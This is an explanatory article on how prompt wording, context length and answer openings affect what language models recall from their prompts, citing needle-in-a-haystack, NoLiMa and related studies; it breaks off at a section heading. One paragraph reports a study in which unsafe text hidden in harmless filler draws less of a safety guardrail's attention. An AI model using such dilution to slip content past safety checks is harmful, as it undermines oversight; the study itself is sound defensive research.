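# How prompts affect what a language model recalls from earlier input

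## What does it mean for a language model to recall something from its prompt?

A large language model is a program that takes in a prompt and writes what comes next. The prompt may contain a question, a contract, a long conversation or a list of rules. To answer a question about a contract, the model has to use the right clause from among the thousands of words that come before the question. Using information from earlier in the text in this way is called in-context recall.

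In-context recall can fail even when the relevant text is in the prompt. A model can answer as if a rule in its prompt were absent, then apply the rule correctly once someone rewords the question. So parts of a prompt not only carry information but also act as retrieval cues, which help the model find an earlier passage. How reliable these cues are depends on how the model accesses earlier text.

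### Tokens, calls and the context window

Models work on tokens, each a word or part of a word from a fixed vocabulary. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, the design behind almost all current language models, and used a shared vocabulary of about 37,000 tokens for English and German. A transformer writes one token at a time and adds each to its input before computing the next, so the rest of an answer can draw on its opening words.

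The context window is the longest text, measured in tokens, that a model can take in at once. In July 2025, Chroma, which builds search software for AI applications, listed windows of one million tokens (about eight novels) for Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-4.1, and ten million for Meta's Llama 4.

Nothing carries over from one call to the next unless somebody sends it again. A chat looks continuous because the application resends the conversation with every new message. If the application drops an early message, or replaces it with a summary (compaction), the model has no other copy.

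A model also has trained knowledge, which is information stored in its weights during training, so it can name the capital of France when the prompt contains only the question. In *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026), Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues point out that a document search system that keeps its collection in the weights needs retraining whenever the collection changes, while anyone can edit a collection in the prompt. In experiments, it is easy to mistake trained knowledge for recall from the prompt. If the prompt contains *Hamlet* and the question is who kills Polonius, a right answer is poor evidence of in-context recall, since the model could probably have answered without the play. Many tests use invented facts for this reason.

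### How attention reaches earlier text

Attention is the part of a transformer that moves information between positions in the text. The other layers process each token on its own. The model computes three vectors (lists of numbers) from each token: a query, a key and a value. Gershman, Fiete and Irie (2025), in *Key-value memory in the brain*, compare the keys to the index of a book, which helps a reader find the right page but does not contain the page's text. The values are like the text, and the query is like what the reader wants to look up.

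For the token that the model is processing, the computation runs like this:

1. Take the dot product of its query with the key of each token it may draw on, that is, multiply the two vectors number by number and add up the results. A closer match gives a higher score.
2. Divide each score by $\sqrt{d_k}$, where $d_k$ is the length of the key vectors. Otherwise long vectors would produce extreme scores.
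3. Apply the softmax: raise $e$ to each score, then divide by the sum of all the results. The scores turn into positive weights that add up to one.
4. Multiply each value by its weight and add up the products. The sum is what the current token receives from the text.

In the notation of Vaswani and colleagues, with the queries, keys and values packed into matrices, this is

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^T}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

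Their model stacked attention layers, each of which ran eight of these computations, called heads, in parallel. Each head learns its own way of making queries and keys, so different heads match on different things, and some match on repeated tokens.

Today's language models also use causal attention, in which each token can draw only on itself and the tokens before it. Vaswani and colleagues enforced this by setting the scores of all later tokens to minus infinity, which the softmax turns into a weight of zero. When a question comes after the contract, the model therefore computes the keys and values of every clause without using the question. To recall a clause, it has to match the question to those keys.

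Dinh, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Retrieval in Transformers*, tested whether keys are used for matching while values carry the content. They took pairs of prompts with the same structure and length but different right answers, and swapped parts of the attention computation between them. When a model kept a prompt's own queries and keys but received the other prompt's values, the matching still worked but retrieved the wrong content, so the model tended to answer as if it had been given the other prompt.

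### Why attention thins out in long text

Since the attention weights add up to one, all tokens in the text share the same total. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) describes this total as a fixed budget shared by more and more positions. Suppose one relevant token scores 8 and every other token scores 0. The softmax turns 8 into $e^8 \approx 2{,}981$ and each 0 into 1. Among 1,000 tokens, the relevant one gets 2,981 / (2,981 + 999), or about 75% of the attention. Among 100,000 tokens, it gets about 3%, even though its score is still 8.

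| Illustration: score of the relevant token | Scores of the others | Tokens in the text | Share of attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | all 0 | 1,000 | 75% |
| 8 | all 0 | 100,000 | 3% |
| 14 | all 0 | 100,000 | 92% |
| 14 | ten at 13, the rest 0 | 100,000 | 21% |

A closer match and a shorter text therefore both increase the relevant token's share of attention, and a closer match can make up for a longer text. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), the relevant token's lead in score must grow like $\log N$ to hold a constant share among $N$ tokens. In the illustration, a hundred times as much text raises the required score by $\ln 100 \approx 4.6$ points, so a score of 12.6 would restore the 75%. That is a fairly mild requirement if the rest of the text is irrelevant.

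Often it isn't. In the last row of the table, ten near-matches do far more damage than almost 100,000 unrelated tokens. *Let's (not) just put things in Context* (2025) proves more generally that if a constant fraction of the tokens score within a fixed distance of the right one, the right token's share of attention shrinks toward zero as the text grows, even though it still has the highest score. The paper also shows that letting the model write out more reasoning doesn't automatically fix this. Each token the model writes can carry no more of the relevant passage's signal than its own attention to that passage lets in, so at least one of them must first attend strongly enough to the passage.

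Measurements in working models agree with the arithmetic. *LongGuard* (2026) studied safety guardrails, which are models that check text for harmful content, and hid an unsafe passage in harmless filler. As the filler grew, the passage's share of attention fell, and the lost share went to the filler rather than to fixed parts such as the system prompt. When the unsafe passage was repeated, its share was higher at 32,000 tokens than at about 250. This control result is less surprising than it may sound, because the copies' shares add together, but it does suggest that length alone does not reduce a passage's share of attention.

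The most detailed evidence comes from Gollapudi and colleagues, who trained a small, 0.6-billion-parameter model to name the document that answers a query when the whole collection is in its prompt. The model was right 95.8% of the time with 500 documents from MS MARCO, a set of web search questions, but only 0.2% of the time with 10,000 documents, or around a million tokens. In the layer where the model selects its answer, the right document's share of the attention output fell from 0.91 to 0.01, so the output came almost entirely from the wrong documents. The total strength of that output dropped by only about a third.

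Much of the collapse on MS MARCO may come from a harder task rather than from dilution, because Gollapudi and colleagues deliberately filled the collection with lookalike documents. Google's Gemini-3-flash, a commercial model with no special training for the task, fell from 95.0% to 16.2% on the same collections, which looks like the same problem. But a conventional search system they ran for comparison also fell, from 95.5% to 20.2%, even though it scores each document separately and has no shared attention budget to dilute. HotpotQA, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles, separates the two explanations better. The search system fell only from 99.0% to 79.5% on it, while the small language model fell from 97.0% to 0.5%.

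Dilution also depends partly on the model's design. If the lead has to grow like $\log N$, a designer can multiply all scores by a factor proportional to $\log N$ before the softmax. With this change, the small model scored 56.8% on the largest HotpotQA collection instead of 0.5%. *Explaining Length Extrapolation Across Attention Architectures* (2026) reports a similar benefit in another experimental model at 32,000 tokens. The scaling raised that model's accuracy at finding one hidden item from 75% to 100%, and from 4% to 97% when the prompt also contained similar items. Its accuracy at following a chain of variable assignments rose only from 5% to 18%, so a model can still be bad at using text after the scaling restores access to it.

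### The needle-in-a-haystack test

The most common test of in-context recall is finding one hidden item. Greg Kamradt published the original code in *Needle In A Haystack* (2023). The tester puts one sentence (the needle) into a long irrelevant text (the haystack), asks the model for it, and repeats this with the needle at different depths and the haystack at different lengths. *The Needle In a Haystack Test* (Dhinakaran and Jolley, 2024) describes the first version, in which the needle was a remark that the best thing to do in San Francisco is to eat a sandwich in Dolores Park on a sunny day, and the haystack was a collection of essays by the investor Paul Graham. Some versions count an answer as right only if it matches the hidden fact exactly, and others have a second model grade it. The result is a grid of scores by depth and length, where a patch of low scores shows a weak region of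 the context window.

Models now do very well on these grids. The technical report for Qwen3-VL, a model from Alibaba, gives 99.5% accuracy on a video version of the test at a million tokens, or about two hours of footage (quoted in Willison, 2025).

The needle-in-a-haystack test demands little of a model. Chroma calls it simple lexical retrieval, meaning that matching words is enough. A question about the best thing to do in San Francisco repeats most of the needle, and the surrounding essays about startups contain nothing similar, so the right token's attention score is far above the rest. The question also cues the model to look for something, and a model rarely gets such a cue for a rule the user stated an hour ago.

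Scores on harder tasks support this. Gollapudi and colleagues tested MSA-4B, a model built for very long inputs that scores almost perfectly on needle tests. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, it named the right document 59.7% of the time among only 500 documents, compared with 95.5% for the conventional search system. Models can also do poorly when they have to identify missing text. In AbsenceBench, a 2025 test that Willison also discusses, a model gets a text and a copy with parts removed, and has to list what was removed. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 95.4 on number sequences but 30.9 on code changes from GitHub. One plausible reason is that a missing line has no key in the copy for a query to match.

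A good needle score is worth having, because a model that fails the test can hardly be trusted with anything subtler. But the score shows only a minimum level of ability, and people often quote it as if it showed the full extent of what the model can recall.

### Available and accessible

Psychologists have long studied failures of this kind in people. In *Availability Versus Accessibility of Information in Memory for Words*, Tulving and Pearlstone (1966) distinguished information that is available, meaning some trace of it survives in memory, from information that is accessible, meaning the person can retrieve it under the conditions of the test. They used data from 929 high-school students in the Toronto area, who heard lists of up to 48 words. A category name came before each word or group of words, such as "weapons" before "bomb" and "cannon". The students then wrote down the words they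 remembered, half of them on blank lines and the other half on a sheet with the category names.

Until then, all the students had received the same treatment, so a difference in recall had to come from retrieval. On the hardest list, 48 words from 48 categories, the category names added 19.8 words to the roughly 16 that students recalled without them, a gain of 126%. Guessing could explain only a small part of the effect. The names helped students recall words from more categories, but not more words from each category they remembered at all.

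Those students had heard the category names while learning the words. Thomson and Tulving (1970), in *Associative Encoding and Retrieval*, tested whether a good hint also helps when people have not seen it during learning. Participants studied a word such as BLACK beside a weakly related one, "train", and were then tested with either "train" or the strongly related "white". In the second experiment, they recalled 18.3 of 24 words with the weak cues they had studied, about 5.5 with strong cues they had not studied, and 7.1 with no cue.

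The first experiment had been less clear-cut, because the strong new cues did help somewhat (13.9 words recalled, against 10.7 without a cue). Thomson and Tulving suspected that some participants had simply ignored the weak cues during study, so in the second experiment they first ran two lists to get people into the habit of using them. But the sudden switch to new cues might then have confused people, and they ran a third experiment to test this.

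Tulving and Thomson developed the idea in 1973 as the encoding specificity principle: a cue works to the extent that it overlaps with what the person encoded during learning. In their best-known demonstration, people produced the studied words themselves in response to strong hints, then often failed to recognise them as words they had just studied.

Attention is similar enough to human memory for the comparison to be useful. Keys correspond to the encoding and a query to the cue, and retrieval depends on how well they match and on which other keys also match the query. Gershman and colleagues show that the softmax formula belongs to the same mathematical family as several older models of human memory. They argue that human recall, too, is limited by retrieval long before it is limited by storage.

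A language model can also show a rough counterpart to a memory that is available but not accessible. In the small model of Gollapudi and colleagues, with 5,000 documents in the prompt, at least one of the sixteen heads in the decisive layer ranked the right document first for 33% of the queries, but the model named that document for only 18.8%. If the heads ranked documents at random, at least one would put the right document first for about 0.3% of queries, so chance doesn't explain the 33%, and the model failed to use some of these matches in its answers.

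The analogy breaks at the point where human memory is most fragile. A transformer still has the full text. Tulving and Pearlstone could not rule out that some of the unrecalled words had really gone, whereas anyone can open a prompt and check that the sentence is there. As long as it stays in the context window, a standard transformer also keeps its keys and values intact, and a failure has to lie in finding the sentence or in using it. (A recurrent model, which squeezes earlier text into a state of fixed size, is more like a person in this respect.)

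The strict form of encoding specificity does not necessarily hold for transformers either. Training shapes which queries match which keys, so "white" might well retrieve BLACK regardless of which word appeared beside BLACK in the prompt. Dinh and colleagues applied the principle to language models and report that distinctive keywords serve as the cues. However, their keyword experiment used passages from books that the models had memorised in training, so it is evidence about trained knowledge and leaves the question open for text that a model first receives in its prompt.

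## How much can a small change of wording alter what a model recalls?

A model's score on a needle-in-a-haystack test can depend heavily on which sentence the tester hides. In 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo scored 100% with one needle and 68.2% with another, with the same surrounding essays and instructions. Researchers have since found that changing only the few words that follow a fact can shift results by up to 95 percentage points. The opening words of the answer can matter just as much.

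### Three needles in the same haystack

Machlab and Battle (2024), in *LLM In-Context Recall is Prompt Dependent*, ran the test on nine models, again with Paul Graham's essays as the haystack. One needle was about an invented company: "PistachioAI received a patent before its Series A" (an early round of investment). Another was the familiar remark about eating a sandwich in Dolores Park, San Francisco. A third moved that remark to two invented places, Thornfield Hollow and the Harmony Glen Nature Preserve. Each question repeated several words from its needle, and every prompt included the same instruction to use only the information provided.

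They combined 35 haystack lengths with 35 depths, which gave 1,225 prompts per model and needle. For GPT-4 Turbo, they used only 25 of each to save money. GPT-4 Turbo graded all 31,275 answers, including its own, from 1 for unrelated to 5 for completely accurate. A model's score is its share of the possible points. Scores slightly overstate recall, because a model that failed every time would still get 20%. If GPT-4 Turbo's answers about San Francisco were all either perfect or unrelated, a score of 68.2% would mean it got about 60% right.

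| Model | PistachioAI | Thornfield Hollow (invented) | San Francisco (real) | Invented minus real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 100.0% | 93.7% | 68.2% | +25.5 |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 98.3% | 94.8% | 90.5% | +4.3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo 1106 | 99.9% | 99.8% | 98.9% | +0.9 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo 0125 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.4% | +0.6 |
| WizardLM 70B | 100.0% | 99.8% | 99.8% | 0.0 |
| Llama 2 70B | 100.0% | 99.4% | 99.8% | −0.4 |
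| Mixtral 8x7B | 99.8% | 96.7% | 98.8% | −2.1 |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 43.6% | 40.9% | 44.1% | −3.2 |
| Llama 2 13B | 99.9% | 94.1% | 97.4% | −3.3 |

Machlab and Battle attributed GPT-4 Turbo's low score to competition from knowledge it learned in training. Its training text must have contained plenty about San Francisco and presumably nothing about Thornfield Hollow. The wrong answers fit this explanation well, since the model recommended the Golden Gate Bridge, Fisherman's Wharf and a ferry to Alcatraz instead of the sandwich.

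The other models fit it much less well. On average, the remaining eight did 0.4 points better with the real city than with the invented one, and Llama 2 13B did 3.3 points better. (Machlab and Battle list Mistral 7B v0.1 among the models that did better with the invented city, but by their own scores it did better with the real one.) One possible reason is the length of the haystack. GPT-4 Turbo failed more often once the haystack passed about 32,000 tokens, and none of the other models could take in more than that. Trained knowledge might override the needle only when the needle is already hard to recall.

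Three needles are too few to establish why the scores differ, particularly as the needles differ in more than one way. Essays about startups may well mention San Francisco outside the needle, and each mention would partly match the question, whereas Thornfield Hollow appears only in the needle and the question. Trained knowledge also can't explain why GPT-4 Turbo scored 6.3 points lower on Thornfield Hollow than on PistachioAI, since both are invented. The experiment does show that one needle is not enough to measure a model's recall.

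The text around a needle can also affect a model's answer. In one prompt, the San Francisco sentence happened to come just before a passage in which Graham gives OS X, Apple's operating system, as the reason for something else. Llama 2 13B answered that the best thing to do in San Francisco is to eat a sandwich in Dolores Park, because OS X is beautifully designed. This answer scored 3 out of 5, although it was a fair reading of the prompt.

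### When the prompt contradicts trained knowledge

A cleaner way to study the competition between the prompt and trained knowledge is to put a false statement in the prompt. In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) gave models statements such as "The capital of Poland is London", then asked for Poland's capital. A model that answers "London" is following the prompt, and one that answers "Warsaw" is using trained knowledge. They built 47,299 of these prompts from 218 countries and tested 31 open models, whose weights anyone can download, ranging from GPT-2, released in 2019, to the much newer Qwen3 and Ministral-3.

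They then kept the false statement and changed only the words after it. Qwen3-14B gave the memorised capital in 0.0% of cases when the prompt continued with an ordinary question and "A:", in 71.0% when it continued with "The capital of Poland is" for the model to complete, and in 95.0% when it continued with "Of course, the capital of Poland is". Qwen3-32B, the largest model in the study, went from 2.1% with the question to 95.2% with the "of course" version.

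Testing Qwen3-14B with only the question would suggest that it always gives the prompt's answer, while testing it with only "of course" would suggest that it almost never does. Fouilhé and colleagues do not identify which features of the wording cause the change. A plausible guess is that "of course" usually comes before something everyone knows, which makes the well-known answer a likelier continuation. In Pythia, a family of research models, "I learned that the capital of Poland is" had the opposite effect, and most sizes gave the prompt's answer almost every time when unrelated text separated that wording from the earlier claim.

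The false statement itself was also easy to strengthen or weaken:

- **Elaboration.** A fluent passage of about 120 tokens that supported the false claim made all 31 models follow the prompt more often, by 19 points at the median.
- **Repetition.** In Pythia, a second copy of the statement was enough to bring every size of model to 85–97% agreement with the prompt.
- **Negation.** Changing "is London" to "is not London" made little difference to the smallest Pythia model, so merely mentioning London did most of the work. In the largest one, the negation cut answers of "London" by 42 points.
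- **Unrelated text.** Fouilhé and colleagues put 128 tokens about plant cells between the statement and the question. One Pythia model then followed the prompt in 93% of cases instead of 29%, but in a small Ministral-3 model the rate fell by 38.8 points.

The plant-cell result is hard to explain as simple dilution of attention, because dilution should weaken the statement in every model. The result is also a good reason not to generalise from one family of models to another.

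Larger models relied on trained knowledge more often, though the relationship was loose (a rank correlation of 0.53 across all the models and types of fact). This is partly because small models have learned fewer facts. Even without a false statement in the prompt, Pythia models up to 2.8 billion parameters could not name the author of any book in the test, so when they repeated a false author from the prompt, they were not overriding trained knowledge. Capitals are a fairer test because models above about 1.4 billion parameters recalled at least 85% of them.

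Training the models to follow instructions had no consistent effect either. It made Ministral-3 give memorised answers 20.9 points more often than its base version, but made Qwen3 give them 12.7 points less often. A model that follows instructions better therefore does not necessarily rely more on its prompt.

The 95-point swing is probably an extreme case for anyone using a chat assistant. Fouilhé and colleagues fed the models raw text without the usual markers for the user's and the assistant's turns. They also cut each answer off after ten tokens, so models that normally reason before answering couldn't. They didn't test closed commercial models because they needed access to the models' probabilities. But the sensitivity was far larger in the newer model families than in GPT-2, where it was modest (7 to 16 points).

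A model should not always follow the prompt. Fouilhé and colleagues give the example of a model trained before the 2026 World Cup final, which would still name Argentina as champions. If the prompt reports that Spain won, the model should use that information. But a model that readily does this is also more likely to accept a false statement that a stranger has inserted into a document. A prompt can help by making clear which sources to trust, but these experiments don't show how reliably that works.

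### Why repeating a claim stops helping

A second copy of a statement helps a lot, but even many copies do not always overcome trained knowledge. Hu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Answers Are Contextually Persuadable*, placed up to 1,000 copies of one asserted answer after a question. Some answers changed almost immediately, others changed only after many copies, and some never changed.

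The attention formula gives a rough idea of why. Suppose that one copy of the claim has a total weight of $a$ before the softmax divides by the sum, and that all the other text together has a weight of $c$. The share of attention that goes to $N$ copies is then

$$\frac{Na}{Na + c}$$

If $a$ and $c$ are equal, one copy gets 50% of the attention, ten copies get 91%, and a thousand get 99.9%. After the first few copies, there is hardly any attention left to gain. The output of attention is a weighted average of the values, so more copies can move it toward the average value of the claim's own tokens but not past it.

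Hu and colleagues prove a version of this for a whole transformer, layer by layer, including the effect of each copy's position. They subtract the model's score for its original answer from its score for the asserted answer, and show that this difference approaches a fixed limit as the number of copies grows. Enough repetition will change the answer if the limit is positive, but no amount will if it is negative.

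The proof needs care when applied to real prompts because it assumes an infinite context window. In that limit, the copies would also draw attention away from the question, which comes before them. The experiments with 1,000 copies are better evidence of what a user would see.

Those experiments covered six open models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. By 1,000 copies, the models' predictions had mostly stopped changing. Hu and colleagues also estimated the limit from the models' internal values and used its sign to predict whether an answer would change. At 1,000 copies, they were right in about 80 to 86% of cases on average, depending on whether the change was from right to wrong, wrong to right, or one wrong answer to another. The estimate requires running the model on the prompt with all its copies, so it helps explain a change but is not much use for forecasting one.

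The Pythia results are consistent with this, as four or eight copies added little beyond the effect of two. Saying an important fact twice may well be worthwhile, but saying it ten times is unlikely to help much more. Both studies repeated bare assertions, so a new reason or a supporting passage could still influence a model when repetition doesn't.

### The opening words of the answer

A model draws on what it has already written, so the beginning of an answer can also act as a retrieval cue. Some systems let the user write that beginning and have the model continue it, which is called prefilling. The best-known example of prefilling affecting in-context recall is Claude 2.1, which Anthropic released in 2023 with a context window of 200,000 tokens.

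When Greg Kamradt ran his needle test on Claude 2.1, performance fell sharply above about 90,000 tokens, especially for needles in the middle and towards the end, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's best Claude 2.1 feature suffers the same fate as GPT-4 Turbo*. Anthropic replied in December 2023 that starting Claude's answer with "Here is the most relevant sentence in the context:" raised the score on Anthropic's evaluation from 27% to 98% (Willison, 2023).

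Anthropic described the original failure as reluctance. In a passage from its post quoted in AI Sidequest's *Claude fights back against "one weird trick"*, the company explains that it had trained Claude 2.1 on data meant to reduce inaccuracies, partly by teaching the model not to answer from a document that doesn't contain enough information to justify the answer. A needle is by design a sentence that doesn't belong, and Anthropic believed the training had made the model wary of relying on such sentences. In a document about its models, Anthropic also describes scoring uncertain answers separately from incorrect ones.

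The Decoder's *Anthropic's long context "prompt hack" shows the weirdness of LLMs* reports that Anthropic's researchers inserted a line declaring November 21 "National Needle Hunting Day" into a legal text, and that Claude 2.1 would not confirm the holiday when a user asked about it. That is a defensible way to treat a stray line in a legal document. With the added opening, the model only had to pick out the most relevant sentence, rather than confirm the holiday.

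There is decent evidence for Anthropic's explanation. Claude 2.1 did not have the same trouble with sentences that belonged naturally in the document, as it would have if it were unable to find single sentences. The added opening also contained none of the needle's content, so it could not have helped by sharing distinctive words with the needle (see the section on word overlap below).

But reluctance may not fully explain the improvement. The Decoder reports that the opening also improved answers about sentences that were in their proper place, which gave the model less reason to be wary. The opening words could also have helped the model search, by making it look for a sentence to quote before it committed to an answer. The rise from 27% to 98% doesn't show how much each effect contributed, because either would produce correct answers.

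The result also changes how to interpret a failed needle test, because a refusal and a failed search look the same on Kamradt's grid. In Tulving and Pearlstone's terms, the sentence was available, and in many of the cases counted as failures it was probably accessible to Claude 2.1 too.

Users of current Claude models can no longer apply this remedy in its original form. *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*, part of Anthropic's earlier documentation, recommended the technique, saying that "a little prefilling goes a long way". According to Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, which covers its latest models, support ended with the Claude 4.6 models, and developers who write the start of the final answer now get an error. Anthropic says newer models follow instructions well enough to make most uses of prefilling unnecessary.

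For long documents, Anthropic still advises asking Claude to quote the relevant parts before it starts on the task. This should work in much the same way as the prefilled sentence, since the quotations become part of the text that the model draws on, but it depends on the model doing what the user asks, whereas the prefilled sentence was already in the response. Newer models can also do some of this unprompted, because they can write out their reasoning before the answer. On Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2, for example, users can't turn this reasoning off.

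### Giving the model the first token of the answer

Two recent papers go further and give the model part of the right answer. Both test what the model learned in training, with no document to search, so their results are not direct evidence about in-context recall. They do show in detail how the start of an answer can act as a retrieval cue.

Both papers borrow from research on the tip-of-the-tongue state, in which a person knows a word but can't produce it. People in this state can often guess the first letter, and hearing the first sound often brings the word back. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) tested an equivalent cue on 16 open models with between 270 million and 72 billion parameters. They asked trivia and search questions, then started the model's answer with the first token of the correct answer. They excluded questions with single-token answers, since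 the cue would have been the whole answer.

The cue corrected between 22% and 49% of the errors, depending on the model, but it also made some correct answers wrong. For Llama-3.1 70B, it corrected 46.7% of 3,058 errors and turned 4.2% of the correct answers into errors. Larger models made fewer errors, but the cue corrected between 40% and 50% of errors in all but the three weakest models.

The cue's content was essential. A random token in the same place lowered accuracy by 22.7 points on average, and lowered it for every model on every set of questions. In checks on Llama-3.1, a plausible but wrong first token also lowered accuracy, while a generic opening made no difference. The model mostly continues from the first token it has, whether that token is right or wrong.

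One objection is that the right first token is a hint. Someone who doesn't know which city hosted the 1900 Olympics could still reasonably guess "Paris" if told that it starts with "P". Sok and colleagues consider this objection and give several pieces of evidence that hinting is not the full explanation.

The models could often reach the same answers without the cue. When Llama-3.1 8B reasoned through each question 16 times, at least one attempt was right for 77% of the questions that the cue had corrected, compared with 59% of all the questions it had got wrong. The cue worked best when the model had nearly started correctly on its own. It fixed about two thirds of the errors in which the right token had been the model's second to fifth choice, but under a third of those in which that token ranked below 1,000th.

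They also ran a more careful control on four models. They paired questions with the same type of answer, such as two questions about cities, and tested each question with the first token of its own answer and with the first token of its partner's. They chose pairs for which the model had given the two tokens about equal probability. If a cue were only a hint, the model should continue "L" for London as confidently as "P" for Paris. The models were more confident after the right token in 60% to 67% of cases, where chance would give 50%. This preference is real but modest, so hinting probably accounts for a good part of the gain.

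Users can't get better answers this way, since they would need to know the answer to supply its first token. Sok and colleagues tried a search that didn't require knowing the answer, in which Llama-3.1 8B generated answers starting with 36 different characters and ranked them by its own scores. This helped little, because the model usually still gave its original wrong start the highest score.

### Words that a model can recognise but not produce

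In *Knowing Without Naming*, Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave six open models 1,503 English and 903 Chinese definitions and asked for the word that matched each one. They used a stricter standard for failure, counting a word as failed only if the model missed it in 21 attempts. They then tested whether the model could pick the word out of four options, and whether it could recall the word when given its first letter (or first character, in Chinese).

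One definition described a belief that countries should manage their international relations without involving others. Qwen2.5-72B answered "isolationism" all 21 times, but the intended word was "unilateralism". The model picked "unilateralism" whenever it was among the options, and produced it in 20 out of 20 attempts when told that the word began with "u". It never produced the word when given a wrong letter or no letter.

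The other results were less tidy, but the effect was large. To allow for words that would have turned up eventually, Xia and colleagues compared the cue with 20 more attempts without one:

| Help given after 21 failed attempts | English words produced | Chinese words produced |
|---|---|---|
| None, 20 more attempts | 11.2% | 4.5% |
| Correct first letter or character | 61.6% | 34.3% |
| Wrong first letter or character | 4.8% | 1.3% |

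Models did worse with the wrong letter than with no letter, much as they did with the random token in Sok and colleagues' study. When Xia and colleagues gave the first letter of an invented English word, the models produced that word in none of 1,600 cases, so the cue did not bring out just any string.

This looks like the difference between available and accessible memory that Tulving and Pearlstone described, and Xia and colleagues use the same terms. They caution, however, that a model could be either retrieving the word or searching for any word that fits both the definition and the letter, as people do with a crossword. In English, the models still favoured the right word over an alternative that fitted the definition equally well, but this comparison used few items. In Chinese, there was no clear preference.

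The two papers also appear to conflict. Xia and colleagues ran the same cue test on 300 facts that were not about naming words and recovered only 2.0% of them, whereas Sok and colleagues corrected up to half of the errors on factual questions. The tests differ enough that both results could be right. Sok and colleagues counted a question as failed after one attempt, so many of the answers were easy to recover. A token also often contains more of the answer than a letter does, and the 300 facts included arithmetic, where a first digit helps little.

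Xia and colleagues let the models answer either that a word was on the tip of their tongue or that they did not know it. The models were about equally likely to give the first answer whether or not they could later recognise the word. So a model's answer about whether it knows something is a poor guide to whether a better cue would help.

The right first token would plausibly help at least as much with text in the prompt. Some attention heads match on repeated tokens, so the first word of a clause could lead the model to that clause. Neither paper tested this, and a user who is looking for the clause may not know how it begins. In practice, that leaves generic openings such as the one Anthropic used. A generic opening did nothing for Llama-3.1's trivia answers but raised Claude 2.1's score from 27% to 98%. Such an opening contains no part of the answer, so it probably helps most when the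 model can already find the right passage but wouldn't otherwise use it.

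## Does the question have to share words with the text it asks about?

A model can find the right passage from a question that shares no words with it, but it does so far less reliably in a long text than in a short one. With 32,000 tokens in the prompt, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B was right 98.5% of the time when the question repeated the passage's key phrase, but only 25.9% of the time when connecting the question to the same kind of passage took two steps of general knowledge.

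Ordinary needle tests don't show this difference because their questions repeat most of the needle's words. The scores above come from a test that removes the shared words.

### The NoLiMa test

*NoLiMa* (Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues, 2025) uses questions that a model can connect to their needles only through general knowledge. In one needle, a character called Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question is which character has been to Dresden. The opera house is in Dresden, so the answer is Yuki, but the city's name appears only in the question. In a harder version, the question is which character has been to Saxony, the German state that contains Dresden, so the model has to connect the opera house to the city and then the city to the state.

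Other pairs depend on everyday facts. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues, 2026) reuses some of them and gives an example in which a character called Stuart mentions that he has been vegan for years. The question is which character cannot eat brandade, so answering it requires knowing that brandade contains fish and that vegans don't eat fish.

The test has 58 needle-question pairs. Modarressi and colleagues built the haystacks from passages of books and filtered out text that might accidentally answer a question. They put each needle at 26 depths in each of five haystacks, which makes 7,540 trials for each text length.

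GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model at the time, had one of the better results, but its score still fell from 99.3% on short texts to 69.7% at 32,000 tokens. At that length, 11 of the 13 models in the study scored half their short-text score or less, although their developers advertised context windows of at least 128,000 tokens.

The short-text scores suggest that the strict form of encoding specificity fails for transformers when the prompt is short. For GPT-4o, "Dresden" was an excellent cue for a sentence about the opera house, even though the two had never appeared together in the prompt. In long prompts, the models behave more like Thomson and Tulving's participants, because a sensible cue is much less effective when it doesn't match the original wording.

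### How much the shared words are worth

A fall from 99.3% to 69.7% doesn't by itself show that the missing words are to blame, since needle tests of every kind get harder with length. The best evidence is a comparison in which Modarressi and colleagues kept the length at 32,000 tokens and changed how the question referred to the needle. These are the scores for Llama 3.3 70B:

| What the question mentions | Question alone | Answer listed among options |
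|---|---|---|
| The needle's key phrase ("Semper Opera House") | 98.5% | – |
| Something one step away ("Dresden") | 56.2% | 93.1% |
| Something two steps away ("Saxony") | 25.9% | 87.2% |

The 98.5% shows that this model could find one sentence among 32,000 tokens. It had trouble at that length only when the question referred to the sentence indirectly.

The right-hand column is more surprising, because listing the right character among several options brought back most of the lost accuracy. The options probably helped by restoring the shared words. "Yuki" appears in the needle, so the model can look up each name, find what the text says about that character, and check whether it fits Saxony. Guessing can't explain the gain, since even a choice between just two names would have raised 25.9% to only about 63%. The model evidently had enough geographical information to answer, but without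 the options it had no way to find the sentence.

This is another case of information that is available but not accessible. Xia and colleagues similarly found that models could pick out words they had failed to produce, but here the information was in the prompt.

Answer options can help for other reasons too. *Robustness and Reasoning Fidelity of Large Language Models* (2026) found that models looking for planted information in long Java and COBOL files consistently did better when the question came with options. The paper's explanation is that without options, the models found the right place but had trouble putting the answer into exact words. That makes sense for program code, but it is a weak explanation for NoLiMa, where the whole answer is a single name.

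Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) raises a different objection: 42 of the 58 NoLiMa pairs (72.4%) require outside knowledge, so the test measures two abilities at once. Llama's scores with answer options partly answer this, since the model had to know the same facts with or without the options.

Chroma also ran a test that relied less on outside knowledge. For each of two questions, one about writing advice and one about search software, its researchers wrote eight needles that answered the question in wording more or less similar to it. They measured similarity by using embedding models to turn the sentences into vectors and comparing those. Across 18 models, accuracy fell faster as the text got longer when the needle was less similar to the question. The stronger models did well on short texts even with the least similar needles, so obscure wording alone doesn't explain their errors on longer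 texts.

As The Decoder notes, Chroma benefits commercially if models need help finding information in long texts. NoLiMa's similar result, from different researchers using a different design, makes this less of a worry. More seriously, Chroma's less similar needles were also deliberately more ambiguous. The test therefore shows that a loose match between question and passage hurts performance more in long texts, but not how much of that effect comes from the wording alone.

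### Why a loose match is enough in a short text

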